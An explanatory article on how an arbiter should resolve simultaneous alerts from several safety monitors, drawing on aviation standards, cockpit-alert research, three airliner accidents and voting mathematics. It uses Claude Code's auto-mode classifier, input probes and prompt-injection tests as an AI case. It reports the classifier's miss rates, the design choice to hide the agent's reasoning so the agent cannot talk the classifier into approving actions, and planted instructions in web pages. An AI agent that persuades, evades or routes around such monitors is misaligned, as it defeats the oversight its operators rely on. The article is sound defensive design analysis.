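# Deciding between runtime safety monitors that raise alerts at the same time: priority rules, safe defaults and alarm floods

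## Runtime monitors, alerts and the component that chooses between them

A runtime monitor watches a system as it operates and raises an alert when a specified condition holds. Engineers fit monitors to autopilots, chemical plants and, more recently, AI agents, which are programs that use language models to run commands, edit files and spend money on someone's behalf. An alert often includes a recommended response: log the event, ask a person, block the action, hand control to a backup, or stop.

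Systems that can do serious damage tend to have several monitors, and sometimes more than one raises an alert at once. If the recommended responses differ, a component or person called the arbiter has to turn them into one. The arbiter can be dedicated software, an operator at a console, or just the order in which a program happens to run its checks. Most of the evidence on arbiters comes from aviation and industrial control, and only part of it applies to AI agents.

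### False alarms and misses

A monitor can raise an alert when there is no hazard (a false alarm) or fail to raise one when there is (a miss). Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives measured figures for both errors. Claude Code is the programming agent made by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. In auto mode, a language-model classifier replaces the human approver and checks the agent's riskier actions before they run. The classifier's first stage gives only a yes or no, under an instruction to lean towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reviews the same material, reasoning step by step, and decides.

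Alone, the first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages running, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. The false-alarm rates come from 10,000 real actions, but the miss rates come from only 52. The 17% therefore represents about nine actions, and the true rate could differ substantially.

Suppose 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous (an invented number). At these rates, the first stage alone would catch about nine of the ten and block roughly 850 harmless actions. Both stages together would catch about eight and block 40 harmless ones. One extra miss for some 800 fewer interruptions looks like a good trade, but 40 of the 48 remaining alerts would still be false. When hazards are rare, most alerts are false even from a good monitor, so an arbiter that treats every alert as true will mostly respond to false alarms.

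A monitor's miss rate also depends heavily on the hazards used to test it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in a study with 1,053 trials, and 7% of a set of synthetic attacks built by the safety company Apollo Research. The classifier had changed since the earlier test, so the three figures don't show a trend.

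The harm an error does depends on the response attached to the alert. In auto mode, a false alarm does little harm because the agent is told why its action was blocked and usually finds another way. A false alarm that makes an aircraft pull up hard is more serious. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of recommendations from NASA, suggests that designers may have to tolerate more false warnings from monitors that matter more for safety.

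### From the simplex architecture to F3269

Brat and Pai distinguish runtime monitoring, which only observes, from runtime assurance, which combines observation with a function that acts on it. The basic arrangement has an untrusted component that does the work, a monitor that observes it, a trusted backup, and a switch that passes control between the untrusted component and the backup. The backup behaviour is called the recovery function.

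The idea goes back to the simplex architecture, a name that Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 for control systems. Lui Sha brought it into aerospace in 2001 under the slogan "using simplicity to control complexity". Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with a sorting program. Suppose an engineer has a fast sorting routine that nobody can verify and a slow one, bubble sort, with a proof of correctness. The fast routine runs first, inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. A quick check then confirms that the list is in order. If the fast routine runs late or the check fails, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct, whatever is wrong with the fast routine.

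Control systems are harder, because there is often no way to tell whether a single command is right. Sha instead checks whether the system would still be in a state from which the simple controller could keep it stable. The monitor rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest, even though they may not be right. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the older control laws of the 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range that the secondary controller can stabilise.

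The untrusted component can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a nearly 9G turn over Arizona in May 2016. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A monitor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, predicted the impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

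That rescue depended on timing. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer avoid the crash. A monitor therefore has to react some way before the safety limit, while the recovery function can still work. Triggering earlier leaves more room for recovery but also produces more false alarms.

The standards body ASTM International wrote the arrangement into F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft first published in 2017. The second edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It calls the untrusted part the "complex function", which may be a machine-learning system. The standard surrounds this function with an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. It calls the two limits in the car example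 the "trigger threshold" and the "predefined bounds". Crossing the trigger threshold starts a recovery, and crossing the predefined bounds means the whole arrangement has failed.

All of this assumes that the monitor and the recovery function are more trustworthy than the component they guard. ASTM requires designers to build them to the level of assurance that the safety assessment demands. A classifier that misses one dangerous action in six falls far short of that. A program can check exactly, and with little computation, whether a list is sorted, but most of an agent's commands have no comparable test of success. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the dangerous action but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

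### Why one monitor is rarely enough

The most obvious reason to use several monitors is that there are several hazards. A terrain monitor, for example, does not track fuel. ASTM gives this reason in terms of coverage, and adds that designers may also use more than one monitor to reach the required level of assurance. Those monitors may use dissimilar methods and different inputs.

The standard defines coverage exactly. Write M₁, M₂ and so on for the sets of situations in which each monitor can detect trouble, and R₁, R₂ and so on for the sets in which each recovery function can keep the system safe. The coverage of the whole is then

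(M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …)

so a situation counts as covered if at least one monitor and at least one recovery function can deal with it. The formula does not pair them up. Take a drone with two recovery functions, one that lands on the spot and one that flies home. Over a crowd, with a full battery, only flying home is safe. The formula counts the situation as covered, but the coverage is real only if the arbiter picks the right function. Every monitor or recovery function that a designer adds enlarges the coverage on paper, and it also gives the arbiter more ways to choose badly.

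Monitors also sit at different layers, because different evidence is available at each. Brat and Pai allow for monitors on a component's inputs, on its outputs and on the computation in between. Claude Code has a similar spread:

- At the input, a probe scans web pages, files and other results for planted instructions before the agent reads them. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning.
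- At the action, the classifier described above can block a command.
- At the output, when a subordinate agent hands back finished work, the classifier reviews what that agent did. It can attach a warning but does not throw the work away.

Anthropic treats monitoring of the agent's written reasoning, where a plan may appear before the agent acts on it, as a complement to these monitors. The action classifier sees neither that reasoning nor tool results. Anthropic removed the reasoning so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the tool results so that a hostile web page could not influence it. This also means the classifier cannot see the page that misled the agent, which is why the input probe exists.

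The combined benefit of the layers is less clear than the design suggests. In an outside test by Trajectory Labs, no planted instruction succeeded against Claude models running in auto mode. But with the permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average, so the models themselves accounted for nearly all of the resistance.

### A running example

A simple invented case can illustrate the rules for arbitration. A company has told a software agent to move a customer database off an old server before the server shuts down permanently at midnight. At 11:40 p.m. the agent is about to run a command that uploads the database to a cloud storage account. Four monitors check the command before it runs.

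| Monitor | Condition for an alert | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Data-leak classifier | The command probably sends confidential data outside the company | Block the command |
| Permission rule | The destination is not on a list of approved ones | Ask a person |
| Spending limit | The command would take the day's costs above $200 | Stop the agent until tomorrow |
| Anomaly detector | The command is very unlike the agent's usual behaviour | Hand over to a backup: a fixed script that copies the database to a spare disk inside the company |

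The classifier and the anomaly detector make statistical judgements, so they can be wrong about whether their conditions are met. The permission rule and the spending limit are nearly always right about theirs, but they still raise alarms when nothing is wrong, for instance when somebody approved the storage account last week and forgot to update the list. Every response also has a downside, because the data disappears at midnight.

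Claude Code has close equivalents of two of these monitors, and they show how easily arbitration can go unnoticed in a program's structure. Its permission rules run before the classifier and so take priority, because an action that a rule allows never reaches the classifier. Anthropic made auto mode set aside very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Anthropic later put data exfiltration in a category that the classifier should never approve, so a user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

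### Is there a hazard, and which response governs?

An arbiter may have to settle two different questions. One is the factual question of whether there is a hazard. Suppose the company buys another data-leak classifier, and it raises no alert when the existing one does. Both monitors check for the same condition, so at least one of them is wrong. More monitors of the same kind would help here, as would better information about how often each one is wrong.

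The other problem is choosing which response to carry out. Suppose the upload really would leak customer data and break the spending limit. Both alerts are correct, but the arbiter still has to decide between blocking one command and stopping the agent for the night. Counting alerts doesn't help, because the spending monitor doesn't check for leaks. The arbiter needs a ranking of harms or of responses.

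In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe the second edition of the standard, which they helped to write and which was still out for ballot at the time. They explain that several monitors can be used for voting or for choosing different recovery actions in different circumstances. They credit part of this thinking to earlier work, including EVAA, a NASA architecture with several monitors. The switch must receive one unambiguous selection, and the designer must supply clear priority logic, but the standard does not prescribe that logic. Nagarajan and colleagues ask researchers to study arbitration between multiple monitors and recovery functions in more detail.

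ASTM's published text requires the safety monitor to output exactly one selection at any moment. A design with more than one monitor must include an arbitrator that evaluates each recommendation and selects the "appropriate" recovery function. If more than one recovery function is available, the design must have a priority scheme. ASTM defines "available" as operational and applicable but does not define "appropriate". It suggests only that a scheme could choose the function with the lowest-risk outcome. Designers should also prevent frequent switching between controllers.

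The 2017 edition gave slightly more guidance. It advised designers to consider the state of the aircraft, the relative outcomes and the differences in recovery time when they set priorities. That list appears in the marked-up comparison of the two editions, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), but is no longer in the main text of the 2021 edition. ASTM's catalogue lists the 2021 edition as active, so the priority logic is still left to the designer.

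Brat and Pai recommend that a scheme with several levels of monitoring be internally consistent, so that monitors and their backups do not conflict. That is a sensible goal for a design review, but it gives an arbiter no basis for choosing when two real hazards arrive together. They too list such multi-level schemes among the areas that need more work.

ASTM wrote F3269 for a single runtime assurance system, and the standard covers several only if they do not compete to control the same output. This restriction matters especially for AI agents. In the running example, the data-leak classifier might come from a security company and the spending limit from the cloud provider, and each could refuse the same command on its own. An aircraft designer with two such systems would have to put a common arbiter above them before the standard applied.

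## When two alerts conflict and when they only coincide

Two alerts that arrive together often need no arbitration. A pilot who gets a terrain warning and a low-fuel warning can pull up at once and then land at the nearest airport. Alerts conflict only if nobody could carry out all the recommended responses in the time available. A silent monitor can also be part of a conflict if the operator or the software treats its silence as a sign that it is safe to continue.

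In the database example, whether two alerts conflict depends a good deal on timing. Asking a person about the upload is compatible with saving the data by midnight if somebody answers at 11:50, but not if they answer the next morning. The table sorts pairs of alerts from that example into five cases, adding a monitor where the original four don't provide a pair for a case.

| Case | Pair of alerts | Do they conflict? |
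|---|---|---|
| Same hazard, same response | Two data-leak classifiers both recommend blocking the upload | No |
| Same hazard, one monitor silent | One data-leak classifier recommends blocking and the other raises no alert | Yes, if silence counts as permission |
| Different hazards, compatible responses | The data-leak classifier recommends blocking the upload, and the anomaly detector recommends running the backup script | No, because the script does not need the upload |
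| Different hazards, incompatible responses | The permission rule recommends asking a person, and the spending limit recommends stopping the agent until tomorrow | Yes, if the person approves the upload, because a stopped agent cannot do it before midnight |
| Same hazard, one level rising and the other falling | The agent uploads in batches. A volume monitor raises its alert level as more data leaves, while a classifier lowers its own because the latest batches hold only product codes | Yes, once the two levels lead to different responses |

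Blocking the upload and stopping the agent are harder to classify. Stopping the agent also prevents the upload, so the two alerts do not strictly conflict, and an arbiter could satisfy both by stopping the agent. The company would then lose its database, a hazard that none of the four monitors covers. If the company added a monitor that recommended making a copy whenever the data had no second copy close to midnight, that recommendation would conflict with stopping the agent but not with blocking the upload. Recommendations that do not conflict can therefore still produce a bad combined response.

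Two responses can also look alike and still conflict. In an example from Kuchar's *White Paper on Multiple Independent Alerting Systems* (1998), a pilot's standard response to one system's alert is a climbing turn, while the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns of other aircraft, recommends a climb. TCAS calculates its climb for an aircraft that is not turning, so the climbing turn may leave too little vertical distance from the other aircraft.

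### Kuchar's scheme for two alerting systems

James Kuchar, an aeronautical engineer at MIT, wrote the white paper when airliners were beginning to carry several systems that warned the same pilot about the same kind of hazard. An enhanced ground proximity warning system (EGPWS), with its own sensor information and a terrain database, had just been added alongside the older GPWS. Kuchar covers only such overlaps, not priority between different kinds of hazard, such as an engine fire and nearby terrain.

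Designers can run two overlapping systems in three ways:

- **Simultaneous operation.** Both systems run all the time, as GPWS and EGPWS do. If one fails to detect a hazard, the other may still catch it, but they can disagree.
- **Complete inhibition.** One system is off while the other is on. For example, TCAS produces nuisance alerts when aircraft approach closely spaced parallel runways, so a specialised system could replace it during the approach.
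- **Partitioned operation.** Both systems run, but only one tracks each individual hazard. On the same approach, the specialised system would track the aircraft heading for the parallel runway and TCAS would track all the others.

Using EGPWS and GPWS together depends heavily on what pilots know about the two systems. EGPWS normally alerts first, so a trained pilot who gets an EGPWS alert without a GPWS alert treats it as an early warning. If GPWS alerts first, for instance because of an error in the terrain database, the pilot may distrust a correct GPWS alert. Kuchar is particularly concerned about one system raising its hazard level while the other lowers its own, leaving the pilot to work out which trend is right.

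Inhibition removes most simultaneous alerts but can cause a problem when one system takes over from the other. If TCAS raises an alert seconds before the specialised system takes over, and the specialised system detects no threat, the warning disappears even though the other aircraft has not moved away. Partitioning can make these changeovers more frequent, since responsibility for a single aircraft may pass back and forth. It also allows the two systems to raise alerts about different aircraft and recommend incompatible manoeuvres.

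Kuchar then distinguishes three ways to present "resolutions", which tell the operator what to do. Both systems can give the same kind of instruction without showing which one produced it, which is simple for the operator. One system can describe the situation while the other gives commands. EGPWS and GPWS worked this way at the time, with only GPWS commanding a manoeuvre. Or both systems can give commands independently. The designer then needs a priority rule, because one system may command a climb and the other a descent. Before the Überlingen collision of 2002, TCAS and an air traffic controller gave one crew opposite climb and descent instructions.

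A designer can combine any of the three ways to run the systems with any of the three ways to present resolutions, which gives nine basic combinations. Kuchar does not rank them. The white paper describes the problems of switching between systems as "notional" and supported by little data, and it calls for research on priorities between independent commands.

The scheme fits software reasonably well. Claude Code's permission rules and classifier are an example of partitioned operation, since an action that a rule allows never reaches the classifier. The two cannot conflict over such an action, but no second monitor checks for a mistake in the rule.

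### Song and Kuchar's model of dissonance

Lixia Song, a doctoral student of Kuchar's, turned these ideas into a mathematical model in *Modeling, analyzing, and mitigating dissonance between alerting systems* (2002). Song uses "dissonance" to mean that information from different alerting systems suggests different threat levels or actions. The model represents the state of the whole process as a point in a space with one axis for each relevant quantity, such as distance or speed. Each alerting system raises an alert when the point is inside that system's region of the space. Dissonance is possible when the point is inside one system's region but outside another's.

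A small invented example shows how this happens without any fault. Monitor A raises an alert when two aircraft are less than 30 seconds from collision, and monitor B when they are less than one mile apart. Write r for the distance in miles and v for the closing speed in miles per minute. The two conditions are then

A: r < 0.5v  B: r < 1

The boundaries cross at v = 2, or 120 miles per hour, so either monitor can raise an alert alone while both are working as designed. Two aircraft 0.8 miles apart and closing at 60 miles per hour have 48 seconds left, and only B raises an alert. If they are three miles apart and closing at 600 miles per hour, they have 18 seconds left, and only A raises an alert.

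Song identifies such logic differences and sensor error as the two major causes of dissonance. In *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. I. Modeling and analysis*, Song and Kuchar (2003) develop a method for estimating how often sensor error produces dissonance. In the simplest case, two identical monitors have independent measurement errors. If each raises an alert with probability p in a given situation, the chance that exactly one does is 2p(1 − p). At the threshold, where p is 0.5, they disagree half the time. Well inside the alert region, where p might be 0.99, they disagree about 2% of the time. A brief disagreement near a threshold is therefore normal, but one that persists deep inside the alert region suggests that something is broken.

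Indicated dissonance is a difference in what the systems display, while perceived dissonance is a contradiction in the operator's mind. One can occur without the other, because the operator may know a harmless reason for the difference or may sense a contradiction that the displays do not show. For a trained pilot, an EGPWS alert without a GPWS alert is indicated dissonance but not perceived dissonance.

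Perceived dissonance matters because people may ignore an alert that doesn't fit what they can see. *Designing situation displays to promote conformance to automatic alerts* (2001) describes a flight-simulator test of this on parallel approaches. Some displays showed the reasoning behind the automatic alerts, and others encouraged the pilots to judge the danger on a different basis. Whether the display matched the alerts' reasoning affected how pilots detected collisions and whether they agreed with the alerts. An automatic arbiter has no such perceptions, so it needs an explicit rule for any disagreement that a pilot would have learned to discount.

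Much dissonance is harmless, and a designer needs to find the dangerous part. Song and Kuchar (2003), in *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. II. Avoidance and mitigation*, start from the states that count as a disaster and work backwards to find the earlier states that could lead to them. Any dissonant state among those earlier states belongs to the "dangerous dissonance space". The designer can then change the alert thresholds or the way the operator controls the process. In the example with two aircraft, monitor A could also raise an alert at any distance below one mile. B's alert region would then lie entirely inside A's, so B would never raise an alert alone, but A would raise more alerts, some of them unnecessary.

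Responding to one alert can also set off another. *Initial efforts toward identifying aviation alerting system dissonance* (Song and Kuchar, 2003) examined TCAS together with Airborne Conflict Management, a proposed system that would also warn pilots about other aircraft. In some geometries, acting on an alert from the proposed system could trigger an undesirable TCAS advisory. Song's thesis proposes restricting the manoeuvres that follow the first alert. The same problem could arise in the database example. If the company runs the backup script, its bulk copy of customer records might trigger the data-leak classifier, which would then block the backup.

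Engineers can do only part of this analysis for AI agents. Calculating backwards from a disaster requires a model of how the process moves from one state to the next, and nobody has a model of a language-model agent comparable to the equations of flight. Spending limits and permission lists have exact boundaries, so engineers can check them for overlaps and gaps before deployment, but they know a classifier's boundary only roughly, from tests.

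### Stall and overspeed warnings on two Boeing 757s

In two accidents in 1996, the crew of a Boeing 757 received one warning that the aircraft was flying too fast and another that it was about to stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to keep producing enough lift. These warnings conflict because they call for opposite responses. A pilot reduces thrust for overspeed, but lowers the nose and usually adds thrust to escape a stall.

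Birgenair flight 301 took off from Puerto Plata in the Dominican Republic on the night of 6 February 1996 with a blocked pitot tube, probably because an insect had nested in it. A pitot tube faces forward and measures the pressure of the oncoming air. The aircraft computes its airspeed from the difference between this pressure and the static pressure of the surrounding air:

indicated airspeed depends on p(pitot) − p(static)

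The blockage trapped air in the captain's tube, so the pressure there hardly changed while the outside air pressure fell as the aircraft climbed. The difference between the two grew, so the captain's indicator showed a rising speed. The autopilot used the same reading and kept raising the nose to slow the aircraft, until the true speed was dangerously low.

*Final Aviation Accident Report Birgenair Flight ALW-301*, from the Dominican accident investigation board (JIAA), includes a transcript of the cockpit recording, which gives the following sequence.

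| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:44:25 | The captain reads out two messages, "rudder ratio" and "mach airspeed trim" |
| 03:44:46 | The first officer reports that the other airspeed indicator shows 200 knots and is falling |
| 03:45:28 | The overspeed warning sounds. The captain's indicator shows about 350 knots, but the speed over the ground is 199 |
| 03:45:39 | The warning stops after the captain orders the circuit breaker pulled |
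| 03:45:52 | The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, starts and continues to the end |
| 03:47:17 | The recording ends |

All 189 people on board died. The stall warning was correct. It came from the stick shaker, which used vanes that measure the angle of the oncoming air and did not depend on the airspeed system, according to FAA's *Boeing 757-200*, the US aviation regulator's account of the accident. JIAA concluded that the probable cause was the crew's failure to recognise the stall warning and recover, after a false speed reading and overspeed warning had confused them.

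According to the transcript, the overspeed warning had already been silent for 13 seconds when the stick shaker began, although one passage in the FAA's account describes the two warnings as active together. An arbiter that compared only the alerts active at a given instant would have missed the conflict. To detect it, the arbiter would have needed a record of recent alerts, including those that somebody had switched off.

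In the second accident, on 2 October 1996, the warnings did overlap. Maintenance staff had left tape over Aeroperú flight 603's static ports, the openings through which an aircraft measures the surrounding air pressure. After take-off from Lima, none of the altimeters, airspeed indicators or vertical speed indicators worked properly. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-23A N52AW, Wednesday 2 October 1996* describes stall, overspeed and "too low – terrain" alarms from about 00:55 until the flight ended some 16 minutes later.

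SKYbrary's *B752, en-route, vicinity Chancay Peru, 1996*, which summarises the official investigation, explains that false overspeed warnings led the crew to reduce thrust, and the low thrust then caused a real stall warning. At one point their instruments showed 370 knots while the controller's radar showed a ground speed of 220 knots.

The same crew also received terrain warnings, which the captain took to be false because the altimeter disagreed and the controller had repeatedly confirmed the altimeter's reading. But the altitude on the controller's screen came from the aircraft's own transponder, which relied on the same faulty pressure measurement. The radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio waves off the surface, were working. About two minutes after the controller gave an altitude of 10,000 feet, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 70 people on board.

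Aeroperú 603 therefore combined two of the cases in the table. The stall and overspeed warnings called for incompatible responses. No alert opposed the terrain warning, but the captain rejected it because the other instruments showed a normal-looking altitude. SKYbrary lists a recommendation that Boeing implement systems to avoid contradictory alarms, with the stall and overspeed warnings as the example. Suppressing one of the two would be a crude way to do that, and on these flights, suppressing the stall warning would have removed the correct one.

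### A stall warning that stopped as the stall deepened

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its pitot tubes, so the crew lost reliable airspeed readings. The pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the pilots never referred to it.

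The warning then stopped, although the stall was getting worse. The A330's computers treated measurements of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. Air was reaching the aircraft so steeply from below that the measured speeds fell below that limit, and without a valid angle the system could not raise a stall warning. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measurements became valid and the warning returned, so a pilot who judged each action by the warning would have learned to keep the nose up.

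Here the conflict was between a single monitor's outputs at different times. The stall warning was silent both when there was no stall and when the system could not tell, and the pilots could not hear the difference. The Flight Safety Foundation writes that the crew either thought the stall warnings were false or took the shaking of the airframe for a sign of overspeed. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, recommended, among other things, a review of how stall warnings work at very low airspeeds, as Flying's *the final chapter* reports.

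An arbiter therefore needs at least three possible reports from each monitor: alert, no alert and unable to judge. In the database example, the data-leak classifier might not be able to read an encrypted file. If the program records this as "no alert", the arbiter can't tell the most suspicious upload from a harmless one.

### Contradiction as evidence of a sensor fault

Overspeed and stall warnings can occasionally both be right, for instance during a violent manoeuvre at high speed. But when they appear together in an ordinary climb, a faulty measurement is much more likely than two real hazards.

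An example with invented numbers shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose a fault corrupts the airspeed measurement on one flight in 100,000 and produces both warnings half the time. Suppose also that an aircraft with healthy sensors gets both warnings on one flight in 100 million. In 100 million flights, both warnings would appear on about 500 flights with the fault and one without it. When both appear, the fault is therefore almost certain, even though it is very rare and neither warning alone is strong evidence of it.

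JIAA recommended stating in the flight manual that "MACH/SPD TRIM" and "RUDDER RATIO" appearing together may mean the airspeed indicators disagree. The Birgenair captain had read out both messages 87 seconds before the stall warning began. According to the FAA, Boeing eventually added direct messages, "IAS DISAGREE" for indicated airspeed and "ALT DISAGREE" for altitude. With these messages, the crew doesn't have to infer an instrument disagreement from other alerts.

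A contradiction between two alerts does not show which one is false, or that both are. On the two 757s, the same fault produced a false overspeed warning and, through the reactions of the autopilot or the crew, a real danger of stalling. An arbiter that cancelled both warnings would have removed the valid stall warning. An arbiter also cannot always favour the stall warning, because the sensors behind it can fail too, as they did in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

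A better response to a contradiction does not depend on the doubtful measurement. Birgenair's operations manual had a section with nose angles and engine settings for flying safely without trustworthy airspeed, but the crew did not use it. They could also have compared more instruments. JIAA counts five sources of speed information in the cockpit: three airspeed indicators and two ground speed displays. The first officer's reading of 200 knots was close to the ground speed of about 212, and both were far from the captain's 327.

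Software designers can use the same idea wherever two alerts cannot both be true. If one monitor reports that an upload contains the whole customer database and another reports that the file is empty, the arbiter should suspend the upload and check how each monitor read the file. Such contradictions are less common in software than in flight. A data leak and an overspent budget can happen together, so getting both alerts is not evidence of a monitoring fault.

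When two monitors watch for the same hazard, an engineer also has to ask where their information comes from. On Aeroperú 603, the altimeter and the controller's radar showed the same wrong altitude because both relied on the aircraft's blocked static ports. Two data-leak classifiers could also agree and both be wrong if they were built on the same language model or read the same misleading file description.

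## Voting: deciding whether several alerts show a real hazard

Monitors can vote on whether a hazard is real only if they all check for that hazard. For example, a silent fire detector is not evidence that there is no flood. In the database example, a rule that required alerts from two of the four monitors would let a leak through if only the data-leak classifier raised an alert.

Reactor designers use voting among redundant copies of equipment, but not among different shutdown conditions. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, written for two reactors planned in Texas, lists the conditions that shut a reactor down. Any one of them is enough, even if the readings for the others are normal. Voting applies to the relays for one shutdown mechanism, for instance, which connect across the system's separate divisions in a two-out-of-four arrangement, so a single faulty division can neither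 cause that shutdown nor prevent it.

### The k-out-of-n rule

The simplest vote acts when at least k of n monitors raise an alert. Suppose each monitor misses a hazard with probability m, raises a false alarm on a harmless action with probability f, and makes its errors independently of the others. Write C(n, j) for the number of ways to choose j monitors out of n. On a harmless action, the chance that exactly j monitors raise an alert is C(n, j) fʲ (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ʲ. The vote gives a false alarm if j is k or more, so its false-alarm rate is

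F = Σ C(n, j) fʲ (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = k, …, n

During a real hazard, each monitor raises an alert with probability 1 − m, and the vote misses the hazard if fewer than k of them do:

M = Σ C(n, j) (1 − m)ʲ mⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, …, k − 1

For two out of three, these sums come to F = 3f²(1 − f) + f³ and M = 3m²(1 − m) + m³.

Suppose the company has three independent data-leak classifiers that each miss 5% of leaks and raise false alarms on 2% of harmless actions. Suppose also that 100 of every million actions are leaks.

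| Rule | Leaks missed | False-alarm rate | False alerts per million actions | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone | 5% | 2% | about 20,000 | 0.5% |
| One of three | 0.0125% | 5.9% | about 58,800 | 0.2% |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 0.12% | about 1,180 | 8% |
| Three of three | 14.3% | 0.0008% | 8 | 91% |

Two-of-three voting misses fewer leaks and raises fewer false alerts than a single classifier, which explains much of its popularity. Even so, 92% of its alerts are false, because harmless actions outnumber leaks by 10,000 to one. False alerts can be even more common in practice. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large computer-security centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

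Three-of-three voting has by far the best figure in the last column, but it lets 14 leaks in 100 through. The choice depends on how much harm a missed leak does compared with a false alert. Moving from one-of-three to two-of-three adds about 0.7 missed leaks per million actions and prevents about 57,600 false alerts. One-of-three is better only if a missed leak does more harm than about 81,000 false alerts, and three-of-three is better only if it does less harm than about 87. Between those two figures, two-of-three is best.

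The response that an alert triggers also matters. If each false alert delays the agent by a few seconds, 81,000 of them might be acceptable to prevent the leak of a customer database, but if each takes ten minutes of a person's time, they add up to 13,500 hours.

### One-of-two and two-of-three in plants and reactors

Engineers who protect chemical plants and reactors routinely make this choice. Their response is an automatic shutdown, called a trip. A missed trip can lead to an explosion, while a needless one stops production and strains equipment.

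To illustrate the trade-off, suppose each channel (a sensor with its wiring and logic) fails to respond to 1% of real emergencies and gives a false trip signal once in ten years. Technicians need eight hours to find and repair the fault. Let s be the number of false signals per channel per year and τ the repair time in years. A one-of-two system trips needlessly 2s times a year. A two-of-three system trips needlessly only if a second channel gives a false signal before technicians have repaired the first, which happens about 3s × 2sτ = 6s²τ times a year.

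| Arrangement | Emergencies missed | Needless trips |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | One in 10 years |
| One of two | 0.01% | One in 5 years |
| Two of two | 2% | One in about 55,000 years |
| Two of three | 0.03% | One in about 18,000 years |

Adding a third channel and requiring two signals triples the number of missed trips compared with one-of-two, but eliminates nearly all the needless ones. One-of-two still makes sense where a needless trip does little harm. The 18,000-year figure is not credible, however, because the calculation leaves out any event that affects two channels at once.

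Operators also have to decide how a broken channel should vote. In a two-out-of-four system, they can set the broken channel to "tripped", so that it counts as a permanent alert and any one of the other three can complete the vote. Or they can bypass it, so that two of the other three must alert.

A software monitor that cannot return a result raises the same problem. Suppose blocking an upload requires alerts from two of three data-leak classifiers, and one of them cannot read an encrypted file. If the arbiter counts the unreadable file as an alert, either of the remaining classifiers can block the upload alone, with a miss rate of 0.25% and a false alarm rate of 4%. If it counts the file as "no alert", both remaining classifiers must raise alerts to block the upload, and the miss rate rises to nearly 10%.

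### Weighting monitors by their reliability

A simple count gives a poor monitor the same vote as a good one. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the best way to combine yes-or-no decisions from given detectors. Each monitor i adds one of two numbers to a total:

ln[(1 − mᵢ) / fᵢ] if it raises an alert

ln[mᵢ / (1 − fᵢ)] if it does not

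The fraction is the number of times likelier that output is during a hazard than without one. Bayes' rule multiplies such fractions for independent monitors, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If p is the share of actions that are hazardous, the arbiter should act when the total exceeds

ln[(1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a miss)]

Suppose classifier A misses 5% of leaks and raises false alarms on 0.1% of harmless actions, while B and C each miss 20% and raise false alarms on 10%. An alert from A adds 6.86 to the total, and its silence subtracts 2.99. An alert from B or C adds 2.08, and its silence subtracts 1.50. If one action in 10,000 is a leak and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is ln(9,999 / 1,000), or 2.30.

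When only A raises an alert, the total is about 3.9, so the arbiter should block the upload. When B and C raise alerts and A does not, the total is about 1.2, so the arbiter should let the upload proceed. A majority vote would get both cases wrong. At this threshold, the result always matches A's output, so the company gains nothing from running B and C. If a miss were 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would fall to about zero, and alerts from B and C together could block the upload even when A raised none.

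The formula also makes the same-hazard condition exact. A spending limit presumably raises alerts as often on harmless uploads as on leaks. In that case, 1 − m equals f, both logarithms are zero, and the monitor does not affect the vote. An anomaly detector could reasonably get a small weight if leaks tend to involve unusual commands.

*Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) explains that the weighted rule reduces to k out of n when all monitors have identical error rates. The limits of 87 and 81,000 false alerts in the earlier example follow from the same formula. Monitors with different error rates may need a rule other than k out of n. There are 168 ways to combine four yes-or-no outputs so that an extra alert never cancels a response, and only four of them are k-out-of-n votes.

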